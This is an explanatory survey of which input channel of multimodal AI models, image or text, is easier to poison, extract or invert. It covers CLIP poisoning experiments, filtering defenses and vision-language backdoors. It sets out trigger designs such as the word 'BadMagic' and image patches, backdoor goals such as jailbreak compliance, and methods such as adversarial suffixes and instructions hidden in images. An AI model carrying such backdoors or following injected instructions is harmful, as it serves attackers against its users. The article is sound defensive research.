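# Which input channel of a multimodal AI model is easiest to attack: poisoning, model extraction and data inversion

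## Multimodal models, the three attacks and how to compare channels

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input. A chatbot that answers questions about a photograph takes text and an image; a robot controller may take camera pictures, a typed command and the current positions of the robot's joints. Each kind of input is called an input channel, or modality. An attacker who wants to make such a model misbehave, copy it or recover the data behind it can often choose which channel to use, which raises the question of whether one channel is inherently the easiest to attack. This section starts with how the models are designed, because images and text enter a model in quite different ways.

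### Three designs

Neural networks compute with numbers, so every channel needs an encoder, which turns raw input into a list of numbers called a vector. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has two encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The text encoder reads at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 49,152. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, so CLIP can compare a picture directly with a sentence.

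Training runs in batches of N image-caption pairs. The encoders turn the N images and the N captions into vectors, and the training code computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives an N by N grid with the true pairs on its diagonal. The contrastive loss is the quantity that training pushes down. It is small when each diagonal entry beats the rest of its row and its column:

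$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image i to caption j, and τ, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates matches from near misses. The left-hand term rewards picking the right caption for an image, and the right-hand term rewards picking the right image for a caption. If an image in a batch of three has similarity 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 and 0.05 to the other two, and τ is 0.1, the left-hand fraction is about 0.82. Training aims to reduce the negative logarithm of that fraction, here about 0.20. Nobody labels the images by hand, so the caption is the only evidence of what an image shows, and a false pair in the training data trains both encoders on the wrong match.

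Many vision-language models keep an image encoder of this type and attach it to a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an early example, LLaVA, from three parts:

1. CLIP's image encoder cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and outputs a vector for each square.
2. A projector, in LLaVA a single matrix W, converts each image vector Z into H = W · Z, which has the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words.
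3. The language model receives the converted image vectors and the word vectors in one sequence and writes its answer a token at a time.

Later models have kept this design. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes how LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the picture size to 336 pixels a side. A picture of that size is divided into 576 squares. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same design in Qwen2.5-VL, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with image vectors entering the language model's context like those of any other token. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, compresses each block of two by two image features into one token and also feeds features from several layers of the encoder into the matching layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Developers differ in which parts they train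 and which they freeze.

Image vectors are less constrained than word vectors, which matters for security. A word vector has to come from a fixed table with one row per token, while an image vector can be any point that the encoder and projector can produce, including points that correspond to no word.

An image editor takes a picture and an instruction ("make it afternoon") and returns a new picture. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) builds one from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, working on a compressed version of the picture. The compressed source picture is stacked onto the noisy one as extra channels of the network's first layer, while the instruction goes through the text encoder that Stable Diffusion already used for captions. In training, the network receives a noisy version of the edited picture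 and learns to predict the noise, with the squared error of that prediction as the loss.

When the editor runs, it predicts the noise three times at each step: with neither input, with the picture alone and with both. It then combines the predictions:

$$\tilde e = e(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[e(I,\varnothing)-e(\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[e(I,T)-e(I,\varnothing)]$$

$I$ is the picture and $T$ is the instruction. The user sets the scales $s_I$, which controls how closely the output matches the picture, and $s_T$, which controls how closely it follows the instruction. Each channel's influence therefore depends partly on these settings, and an experiment that compares attacks through the two channels should report them.

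Editors have changed since. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) traces the field from earlier generators steered by CLIP, through diffusion models from 2022 onward, to transformers and unified multimodal systems. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes newer editors in which the tokens of the instruction, the source picture and the picture being generated form one sequence and interact in every layer. *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026) explains that position codes distinguish the source from the target. Attack research lags behind these designs. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) still uses an editor built on Stable Diffusion. It poisons the picture, the instruction or both, and estimates their interaction, which is the effect of poisoning both beyond the sum of the separate effects.

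### Three attacks

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by the direction in which they run between data and models, and the scheme gives a convenient way to keep three of them apart. Poisoning runs from data to model, model extraction from one model to another, and data inversion from a model back to data. (Their remaining class, from data to data, covers things like stripping watermarks from pictures.)

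In poisoning, the attacker only adds or alters training samples, to give the model a fault of their choosing. The fault is often a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as a second loss, the attacker's, which the owner's training run minimizes along with its own. The two measures of success are the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the trigger works, and performance on clean inputs, which has to stay close to normal or the owner will notice something wrong. The attacker's effort is measured by the poisoning rate, the share of the training data they control.

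Model extraction requires only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send queries and read the answers. (With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's parameters.) The attacker uses the answers to build a second model that imitates the original, or to learn the original's hidden design. A copy's success is measured by how closely it agrees with the original on inputs not used to build it, and the attacker's effort is measured by the number of queries.

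Data inversion reconstructs a training sample or a private input, and it has the most varied starting points of the three attacks. The attacker may have only a model's outputs, its full parameters, the gradients that participants exchange when they train a model jointly, or the internal features that a phone sends to a server. The attack succeeds if the reconstruction is close enough to the original, and how close it must be depends on the channel. A blurry face can identify a person, but a phone number with half its digits wrong is useless. Membership inference has the easier goal of testing whether a given sample was in the training data, and it succeeds if it beats guessing by a useful margin. The "training data extraction" described by Wang and Luan is a form of data inversion, not model extraction.

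Other recent surveys classify attacks differently, and none of their schemes ranks the channels. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, classify attacks by the flow of information they disturb. At the model level, they distinguish prediction, learning and "reverse extraction", which includes recovering private training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* bases its scheme on faults in how a model joins and aligns its channels. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, classify by the attacker's goal rather than by channel, because one attack can span several channels and a channel-by-channel scheme would split it across categories.

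Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterize in full, 58 involve image or video inputs, 9 involve audio, and 7 use no visual input; 11 concern attacks at training time. The figure of 58 reflects where researchers have looked, so it doesn't measure how weak the visual channel is. Coverage is also uneven in Kapoor and colleagues' matrix of attacking and affected channels, which lists several works in which membership inference crosses from one channel to another, but none in which model inversion does.

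### Pixels and words

Much of what people believe about the weakness of images comes from attacks on finished models, in which someone alters an input until the model errs. Pixels and words do differ in these attacks. A pixel of a color image holds three numbers between 0 and 255, and changing them by a few units is invisible. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of every number's effect on the output, for the whole image at once. The attacker shifts all the numbers slightly in the directions that push the model toward an error, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, but the steps between them are so small that rounding has little effect on the attack.

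Words are discrete, so no word lies halfway between "stop" and "go". An attacker can compute a gradient for the vectors that represent words, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no word. The attacker then has to choose a real word and check whether it still improves the attack. Kapoor and colleagues describe several ways around this. HotFlip uses the gradient to find the characters that matter most and changes only those. Greedy Coordinate Gradient builds a string of tokens that breaks a chatbot's safety training when a user appends it to a request. TextFooler uses no gradients. It deletes each word in turn to see how far the prediction moves, then replaces the important words with words of similar meaning.

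An attacker has far more possible inputs to choose from in an image than in a short text prompt. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the attacker can change each value by up to 8 steps in either direction, each has 17 possible settings (slightly fewer for values near 0 or 255). That allows 17^150,528 images, which is roughly 10^185,000, or about 615,000 bits. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 32,000^20 combinations, which is about 10^90, or 299 bits.

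The comparison favors text more than it appears to, because it allows only invisible changes to the image but lets the attacker rewrite the whole prompt. If the prompt also had to keep its meaning, with five acceptable choices at each position, about 10¹⁴ prompts would remain.

Still, the number of possible inputs doesn't show how many of them would work, and it has almost no bearing on poisoning. An attacker planting a backdoor needs only one trigger, which can be an odd word or a colored square in the corner of a photo. Success depends on how firmly training ties the trigger to the chosen output and how many samples that takes. For data inversion, a larger count makes a channel harder to attack, if anything, because the attacker wants to recover one particular input. An unknown image has about 1.2 million bits to fill in, compared with 299 for the unknown prompt. That overstates the difficulty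 of recovering the image, because neighboring pixels resemble each other and a rough likeness may be good enough.

### Four meanings of "more exploitable"

Two research groups that test the same model and disagree about which channel is weaker may both be right, because one may compare attack success at equal budget and the other the budget needed for equal success. A defender may care more about how easy an attack is to detect, or whether an attacker can reach the channel at all.

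As an invented example of this conflict, suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about product photos. An attacker plants a backdoor whose trigger is either an odd word in the question or a small mark in the photo. The attack success rate grows with the number of poisoned samples as follows.

| Poisoned samples | Trigger word | Trigger mark in the photo |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 50% |
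| 100 | 50% | 55% |
| 200 | 95% | 60% |

With 200 samples in each channel, text is more exploitable, with a success rate of 95% compared with 60% for the image. For an attacker who needs only a 50% success rate, the image is easier because it takes 50 samples, while text takes 100. If the company runs a filter that catches three out of four samples with the odd word and none with the mark, only 50 of the 200 text samples get through. The success rate for text then drops to 20%, so the image is more exploitable even with 200 samples in each channel. If the company's staff write all the questions and only the photos come from outside, the attacker can't use the text trigger at all.

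Poisoning attacks on different channels can at least be compared by the number of altered samples. Model extraction attacks can be compared by the number of queries or their cost in money, although an image query may cost more than a short text query. Alterations to a single input have no common unit across channels. Jain and colleagues write the usual constraint as $\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i$, which means that the size of the change $\delta_i$ to channel $i$ must not exceed the limit $\epsilon_i$ set for that channel. The formula doesn't specify how many steps of pixel color equal one replaced word.

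Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) ran into this problem in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*. They had four vision-language models locate objects in pictures while a search program degraded the picture (blur, noise, fog), the prompt (misspellings, synonyms, distracting text) or both, looking for small changes that spoiled the answer. An attack succeeded when the model's boxes overlapped the true ones by less than a quarter. For the model InternVL3.5 on driving scenes, changing only the prompt succeeded in every case, and changing only the picture succeeded in 83%. But the average strength of the alterations, each on its own scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 for prompts and 0.13 for pictures. Text is therefore the weaker channel when judged by success rate, but the image is weaker when judged by nominal effort.

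That reversal is only an illustration. Weissl and colleagues warn that the two scales measure different things. InternVL3.5 also failed on 89% of the unaltered driving scenes, which left few to attack, and the difference in success was not statistically significant. Their result for Qwen3-VL is firmer. On pictures of a single object, altering the prompt succeeded 43% of the time, altering the picture 4% and altering both 53%. In all three sets of ordinary photographs, prompt changes, alone or combined with picture changes, succeeded significantly more often than picture changes alone, under the same search method and the same cap on total strength.

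People also noticed the damage more often in prompts than in pictures. Human assessors were asked to do the same task on a sample of the inputs made for Qwen3-VL, and they rejected 21.6% of the cases because the prompt was unclear and 11.5% because the picture was unclear. Defenses can also work better on text than on images. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested attacks on models that match images with captions. Image defenses such as JPEG compression did little, while text defenses reduced the attacks' success most, so a channel that is easy to attack may also be easy to defend.

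How easily an attacker can reach a channel depends on the system around the model. Anyone can post a captioned picture where a web crawler will collect it. Writing into a stranger's conversation with a chatbot is harder, but an attacker can hide an instruction in an image that the stranger later uploads. Jain and colleagues list this route among the main threats to multimodal models. A robot's joint sensor readings, by contrast, may never leave the machine.

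### Reliance

Reliance, or dominance, is how much a model's output depends on one channel rather than the others. The channel a model relies on most is not necessarily the easiest to attack. *MM-SHAP* (2022) measures reliance by dividing the credit for an output among the parts of the input and adding up each channel's shares, whether or not the output was correct. *The Cost of Language* (2026) instead replaces tokens with coarse averages and measures the drop in accuracy. Across seven models and six visual tasks, the drop was four times as large when this was done to the text after the image as when it was done to the image, though part of the gap arises because that text contains the question. *When Language Overrules* (2025) compares the attention a model gives to each token, and found that text dominated images, video, audio and time series but not graphs.

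How much a model relies on a channel is only a rough guide to how easy that channel is to attack. A channel with no influence on the output cannot be used to attack the output, but the inference quickly weakens once a channel has some influence. Poisoning can change the reliance itself by teaching a model to respond to a trigger in a channel it otherwise hardly uses. In data inversion, the attacker may not use the output at all, and an encoder can preserve details of a picture that never affect the answer.

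A model's reliance on each channel can also change with the task. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) gave models a picture and a text that supported different answers, then made one of the two harder to read. When both contained arithmetic problems, five of six models shifted more strongly away from damaged text than from damaged pictures. When a chart contradicted a written report, all six, along with the commercial models GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, shifted more strongly away from the damaged picture. The language model alone doesn't determine which channel is more vulnerable, either. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL share a family of language models and a way of splitting text into tokens, but in the tests by Weissl and colleagues only Qwen3-VL was clearly more vulnerable through its prompts than through its pictures.

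## Poisoning encoders trained on images and captions

CLIP learns what pictures show from their captions alone, so an attacker can try to poison it by posting a photo of a dog with the caption "a cat on a sofa". Only the pairing is wrong, since the photo and the caption are each normal on their own. For this kind of poison, the weaker channel is the one whose encoder, image or text, absorbs the false link.

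### The first attacks judged only the image encoder

Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to poison a model of this type, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained CLIP from scratch on two collections of captioned web images: Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC.

Their simpler attack targets a single picture. The attacker picks a wrong label for it, such as "basketball", searches the training set for captions containing that word, and adds copies of the picture, each paired with one of those captions. With three such pairs among 3 million, the trained model had a 40% chance of assigning the attacker's label to the picture, out of 1,000 possible labels. With fifteen pairs among 15 million, the chance was 20%. Carlini and Terzis attribute the attack's success to overfitting, because models learn individual training examples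 closely, including wrongly captioned ones.

Their backdoor attack uses a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard patch as its trigger. The attacker pastes the patch onto many different pictures and gives each a caption that fits the target label. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the model assigned the target label to pictures carrying the patch about half the time.

In a side experiment with 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong whether the training set held 50,000 pairs or 3 million, so the number of poisoned pairs can matter more than the poisoning rate. A second side experiment found that larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million learned it in some training runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

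Carlini and Terzis measured success only on the image encoder, following the convention of most earlier work, which had poisoned images. They say they confirmed that the text encoder can be attacked too, but give no figures. They also designed the poison to make the image encoder learn the false link. Training can fit a false pair by moving the picture's vector toward the caption's, the caption's vector toward the picture's, or both. Pairing one picture with many different captions makes it easier to move the picture's vector, because the alternative is to move dozens of caption vectors. Their results show that the image encoder is easy to poison, but not that it is easier to poison than the text encoder.

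### Mismatched pairs in an image search engine

Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, took up the comparison. They started from a finished CLIP model from OpenAI (the version called ViT-B/32) and fine-tuned it for ten passes over poisoned data. The task was image search, in which a user types a description and the model ranks a collection of pictures by their similarity to it. Yang and colleagues tried three attacks:

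1. With a single target image, the attacker pairs captions about one class of object, such as sheep, with one chosen picture of something else, such as an airplane. Searches for sheep should then return that picture.
2. With a single target label, the attacker pairs sheep captions with various airplane pictures. This is harder, because the model has to return airplane pictures that it never saw in training.
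3. With multiple target labels, the attacker plants two or more of these class-to-class links at once.

Yang and colleagues used two datasets. Flickr-PASCAL combines about 32,000 unlabeled photos from Flickr with half of PASCAL, a set of 1,000 labeled pictures in 20 classes. They kept the other half of PASCAL for testing. COCO has about 123,000 pictures, and they held back 3,900 of those for testing. Nearly every picture has five captions. For the first two attacks, they added 125 pairs that matched sheep captions with airplane pictures to Flickr-PASCAL, a poisoning rate of 0.08%, and 1,420 pairs that matched boat captions with dog pictures to COCO, a rate of about 0.24%. The third attack roughly doubled both rates.

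Two metrics measure the attacks' success. The hit rate at K is the share of test captions for which a target picture appears among the first K results. The average best rank is the position of the highest-placed target picture for each caption, averaged over all captions, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

All three attacks worked. The single airplane picture appeared in the first five results for 93% of sheep captions, and its average rank was 2.2, compared with a baseline of 79. In the class-to-class attack, the average best rank was 2.2 on Flickr-PASCAL (baseline 51) and 15.3 on COCO (baseline 123). The attacks barely affected ordinary searches. On Flickr-PASCAL, the correct picture was among the first ten results for 96.8% of captions after the class-to-class attack, compared with 97.1% for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

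### Freezing one encoder at a time

To find out which encoder stores the false link, Yang and colleagues repeated the class-to-class attack with one encoder frozen, so that fine-tuning could change only the other. They used the same poisoned pairs, poisoning rate, starting model and test captions in each case, which makes the comparison between the two channels unusually well matched.

| Encoder trained | Flickr-PASCAL: hit rate at 1 | at 10 | average best rank | COCO: hit rate at 1 | at 10 | at 50 | average best rank |
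|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.280 | 0.936 | 2.192 | 0.012 | 0.516 | 0.940 | 15.280 |
| Image only | 0.200 | 0.920 | 3.016 | 0.008 | 0.460 | 0.936 | 17.580 |
| Text only | 0.256 | 0.912 | 3.472 | 0.032 | 0.500 | 0.892 | 23.224 |
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.032 | 47.920 | 0.004 | 0.140 | 0.488 | 126.664 |

Training either encoder alone on the poisoned data produces most of the attack's effect. On Flickr-PASCAL, training just one moves the average best rank from 48 to about 3. Freezing either encoder would therefore be a poor defense.

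Which encoder is easier to poison depends on the measure. The attack works better on the image encoder by average best rank, on both datasets, but better on the text encoder by hit rate at 1. Both can be true because an average rank depends heavily on the captions for which the attack goes badly. Suppose one model ranks the target picture 1st for one caption and 9th for another, while a second model ranks it 3rd for both. The first model has the better hit rate at 1 (50% against zero) but the worse average rank (5 against 3).

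The two measures are in fact linked by an identity:

$$\text{average best rank} = \sum_{K=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\text{Hit@}K\right)$$

where Hit@K is the hit rate at K and Hit@0 is zero. A caption whose best target picture sits at rank 9 counts as a miss at K = 0, 1, ..., 8, and so adds nine to the sum. The hit rate at 1 is a single term in this sum, while misses far down the list contribute a great many terms.

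On COCO, the text-only model leads at 1, 5 and 10 results, and the image-only model leads at 20, 30 and 50. Linear interpolation between the published hit rates suggests that about 5 of the 5.6 places separating the two models' average ranks come from beyond rank 50. The image encoder's better average on COCO therefore comes almost entirely from captions for which at least one model failed to put a dog in the top 50 results. An attacker who wants a searcher to see the wrong picture would do slightly better through the text encoder on COCO. On Flickr-PASCAL, the text-only model leads only at the very top, and the image-only model is already ahead at five results (0.856 against 0.792).

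The counts behind these rates are small. Flickr-PASCAL has 125 test captions about sheep, so 0.256 and 0.200 represent 32 and 25 captions. COCO has 250 about boats, and its hit rates at 1 represent eight and two captions. Yang and colleagues ran the Flickr-PASCAL test five times. The hit rate at 1 averaged 0.251 for text only and 0.130 for image only, and the best rank averaged 3.78 and 2.82, respectively. They judged both differences significant, so the split is probably real for that dataset. They don't report repeating the COCO test.

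They don't explain why the encoders differ in this way, and nobody has tested the following possible explanation. When only the text encoder can change, training may pull typical sheep captions right up to the airplane pictures but leave unusually worded ones behind. When only the image encoder can change, the airplane pictures may move toward the sheep captions as a group, which would raise their rank for nearly every caption but leave real sheep pictures as close competitors for first place.

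### Which encoder moves further

Yang and colleagues also measured how far poisoning shifts each encoder's vectors. They computed each test sample's vector in a poisoned model and in a model fine-tuned on clean data, then averaged the cosine distance between the two, which is zero for vectors that point the same way. The image vectors shifted more than the text vectors on both datasets. In the main text, they interpret this as a sign that the image encoder might be more affected.

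Such a result has two plausible explanations. Each picture has about five captions, so by Carlini and Terzis's argument, training can move the picture's embedding more easily than a caption's. Also, in the starting model, pictures of different classes are well separated while captions of different classes overlap, so an airplane picture may have to move further to reach the sheep.

But the result is shaky. When Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement five times on Flickr-PASCAL, the order reversed, and text moved more than images (average distances of 0.103 and 0.094, p = 0.007). With only one caption kept per picture, images moved more again, by 0.047 to 0.044 on Flickr-PASCAL and by 0.064 to 0.047 on COCO. This fits poorly with the explanation based on the number of captions, which predicts that the image encoder's lead should shrink when each picture has just one.

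The distance is also a weak measure of poisoning. It averages over all test samples, most of which don't involve sheep or airplanes. Two fine-tuning runs on slightly different data would also produce somewhat different vectors even without an attack. The freezing test is better evidence because it measures the attacker's goal directly.

### How far the result reaches

The freezing test covers one small version of CLIP and one pair of classes per dataset. Yang and colleagues did run the full attack, with both encoders trainable, on two versions with heavier image encoders, and got similar average best ranks. They also tried every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes. The average best rank was around 10 in most cases, so the sheep-to-airplane link, at about 2, was easier to plant than most. Links to pictures of people were the hardest to plant, apparently because people appear in many pictures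 of other classes, and the correct captions of those pictures counteract the poison. A harder pair of classes might well have changed a result as close as 3.0 against 3.5.

Class choice matters in later work too. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *MP-Nav* that earlier attackers chose their concepts at random. Choosing them deliberately with *MP-Nav* made the class-to-class attack significantly stronger.

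Fine-tuning a finished model also differs from training one. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP from scratch on a million pairs, with the mismatched-pair method of Yang and colleagues as their baseline. They tried to make the model mislabel 24 pictures, using 35 poisoned captions for each. The baseline succeeded for 62.5% of the pictures. Their own method, which selects captions whose background details suit the target class and then generates more like them, succeeded for 95.8%. Both methods used the same pictures and the same number of captions, so better wording alone accounts for the gain.

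Yao and colleagues also planted triggers in the text. They paired each of 20 boat pictures with five unrelated captions, added the rare word "zx" to each caption, and put these 100 pairs (0.01% of the data) into the training set. After training, unrelated captions ending in "zx" returned a boat picture first 92.7% of the time. The checkerboard patch of Carlini and Terzis succeeded about 50% of the time at the same poisoning rate. This difference doesn't show that text is easier to attack, because the patch had to produce one label out of 1,000, while the word only had to bring up any one of several boat pictures. The datasets and training runs also differed.

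The closest test to a repeat of the freezing test is in *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026), which reproduced several published backdoors in CLIP and then swapped encoders between poisoned and clean models. Swapping shows which encoder holds the false link after both were free to learn it, whereas freezing shows which is able to learn it. For the backdoor of Carlini and Terzis, the poisoned image encoder paired with a clean text encoder gave the target label 99.99% of the time. The reverse pairing gave it 9.9% of the time, which is chance level with ten labels.

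The design nearly guarantees that this result points to the image encoder, because the trigger is a patch of pixels and the text encoder never receives pixels. A mismatched pair without a trigger could affect either encoder, but the swap test was uninformative in that case. When Xiang and colleagues reproduced the caption-based attack of Yao and colleagues, it had almost no effect even with both encoders poisoned, so there was no learned link for the test to locate. The failed reproduction also suggests that the attack is sensitive to the setup.

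Xiang and colleagues then built a backdoor into the text encoder by updating it directly. Queries containing the trigger returned the target picture first every time, while systems that used only the image encoder were almost unaffected. This attack requires far more control than posting captioned pictures, but it shows that a text encoder can be backdoored as reliably as an image encoder.

Evidence from other encoders is mostly about images. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that image poisoning succeeded 100% of the time on a fine-tuned CLIP model with smaller image patches and 99% of the time on a fine-tuned model from SigLIP, a related family. On a CLIP model trained from scratch it succeeded 93.1% of the time, though that model was right on only 16.2% of clean images. None of these encoders is very large. The experiments repeat the attack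 with mismatched pairs, but none compares images with text, so the ranking of the two encoders appears not to have been replicated.

### Filtering out mismatched pairs

The caption in a mismatched pair doesn't describe the picture, so Yang and colleagues filtered out such pairs before training. They ran every pair through a separate clean CLIP model and computed the cosine distance between picture and caption. Clean pairs clustered around 0.75 and poisoned ones around 0.85, so they discarded everything above 0.80 and trained on the rest. For the class-to-class attack on Flickr-PASCAL, the share of sheep captions with an airplane among the first ten results fell from 93.6% to 1.6%. The average best rank went from 2.2 to 49.6, about the same as without poisoning. Ordinary image search stayed at 97.0%.

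*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that filtering by image-text similarity works against mismatched pairs. On COCO, the filter removed 99.7% of them, along with 4.7% of the clean pairs. It removed none of the poison from Shadowcast and a version of MP-Nav, two attacks on models that generate text, because those attackers build pairs in which the picture and caption appear to agree.

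*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) presents another detector, which looks for training samples that are outliers among their neighbors. The paper concentrates on poisoned images because most known triggers are visual. When Li and colleagues ran the detector on the mismatched pairs, in which neither the image nor the caption is altered, it caught 0.4% of them. A defense designed for the usual attacks on one channel can therefore miss a cruder attack.

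TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, compares each pair with the rest of the dataset. It finds a picture's ten nearest neighbors and checks whether their captions resemble the picture's own caption, then does the same starting from the caption. It also looks for phrases that recur unusually often and for phrases whose removal would make a caption fit its picture's neighborhood better. The reasoning is that a small set of poisoned samples has to pull the model in the same direction repeatedly, and that this repetition is harder to hide than a single bad pair. TraceGuard removes pairs that rank high on several of these signs. Across 19 attack setups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned data and 5.4% of the clean data.

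Even when the data contained no poison, it discarded 5% to 10% of a single-source dataset and 20% of a mixed one. Removing most of the poison may also not be enough to stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned captions made with the method of Yao and colleagues, yet the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time afterwards, compared with 93.1% before. In a separate control, removing every poisoned pair reduced the success rate to 1.6%. Carlini and Terzis had needed only three poisoned pairs for a 40% success rate, so an attack can still succeed if a detector misses a few. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) therefore scores detectors partly by how much clean data they discard when they have to catch every poisoned pair, which is the more useful figure for a defender.

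### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

Yang and colleagues' other defense repairs a model after poisoning. They fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean pairs from Visual Genome, another collection of captioned images. On Flickr-PASCAL, the hit rate at 10 fell from 0.936 to 0.032 within the first 50 of the 2,110 training steps in a full pass. After five passes, the average best rank was back at 41.7, and performance on ordinary image search had dropped by 1.7 percentage points.

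The defender has to choose the right learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. At a rate a hundred times higher, the average best rank rose to 89, the best of the three settings tested, but 47% of sheep captions still returned an airplane among the first ten results. A defender who looked only at the average would therefore have chosen the worst setting.

Clean fine-tuning was much less effective on a model that had been poisoned from the start. Yao and colleagues used CleanCLIP, a version of this defense that also trains each encoder separately, for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs. The success rate of the plain mismatched-pair attack fell only from 62.5% to 45.8%, and that of their own attack from 95.8% to 75.0%. The two experiments differ in model, data and goal, so the gap could have several causes. A likely one is that Yang and colleagues planted their link in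 a model that had already learned the correct match from 400 million pairs, so clean data only had to restore that match.

Some defenses act during training instead. RoCLIP pairs each picture with the most similar caption from a pool rather than its own, and SafeCLIP first trains the encoders separately, then tries to keep suspicious pairs out of the joint training. In tests by Yao and colleagues, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP cut the plain attack's success rate to 33.3% and 25.0%, but the team's own attack still succeeded 70.8% and 64.2% of the time. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) also re-matches pictures and captions. Re-matching can hurt performance on the clean task. On mismatched pairs in COCO, Li and colleagues found that RoCLIP and TraceGuard reduced the attack by similar amounts, 21 and 20 percentage points, but RoCLIP lowered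 performance on the clean task by 59 points and TraceGuard by half a point.

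## Text triggers and image triggers in vision-language models

Because a vision-language model answers in sentences, a backdoor can make it refuse a question, add a sentence to an answer or describe a picture that isn't there. The attacker can put the trigger in the typed instruction or in the image. In a direct comparison from November 2025, one odd word in the instruction worked nearly every time at a poisoning rate of 1%, while a small patch in the image hardly worked at all. The gap narrows when the image trigger is larger or the attacker supplies more samples, and images offer better ways to hide the poison.

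### How fine-tuning plants a backdoor

Developers teach a vision-language model to follow requests by instruction fine-tuning. Each training sample consists of an image I, an instruction x and a good response y. The model predicts the response one token at a time, and the loss is small when it gives the correct tokens a high probability:

$$\ell(I,x,y)=-\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x,\,I)$$

To make a poisoned sample, the attacker adds the trigger to I or x and changes y to the response they want. Ordinary training then minimizes the average over both kinds of sample, where r is the poisoning rate:

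$$L=(1-r)\,\overline{\ell}_{\text{clean}}+r\,\overline{\ell}_{\text{poisoned}}$$

A poisoning rate of 1% gives the poisoned term little weight, but the model can still reduce it without increasing the clean term, as long as it can tell the two kinds of input apart. This is possible because the clean samples don't contain the trigger.

An attacker who only supplies data can't change how the training loss weights poisoned samples, but one who runs the training can. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss separately over clean and poisoned samples, so the two groups counted equally however few poisoned samples there were. When an image contained their trigger, a pattern of 20 by 20 pixels, the backdoored model inserted a fixed phrase into an otherwise correct caption. A second loss kept the rest of the caption fluent by pulling each predicted word vector toward the correct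 one. They froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the adaptor between them. A follow-up called VLOOD, which Lyu (2025) describes in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, plants the backdoor without access to the original training data.

### Text and images at 1% poison

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares the channels under the weaker assumption that the attacker only supplies data. The team fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 20,000 clean samples and about 200 poisoned ones. Training made two passes over the data and updated the language model and the projector, while the vision encoder stayed frozen. There were five attacker goals:

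1. The model gives a fixed refusal.
2. It answers normally but adds a fixed sentence at the end.
3. It complies with a harmful request (a jailbreak).
4. It calls a car a banana in an otherwise normal answer.
5. It describes the Mona Lisa, whatever the picture shows.

The simplest text trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", inserted at a random place in the instruction. Another was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie.", added at the end. The image triggers were a 30-by-30-pixel patch of random noise at a random place, a wave pattern across the whole image, and a Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image at 20% strength. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

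| Model | Trigger | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Car to banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Word | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |
| | Sentence | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 53.1 | 99.7 |
| | Patch | 0 | 0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| | Waves | 0 | 0 | 31.0 | 25.1 | 8.6 |
| | Blended picture | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Word | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 77.5 | 99.0 |
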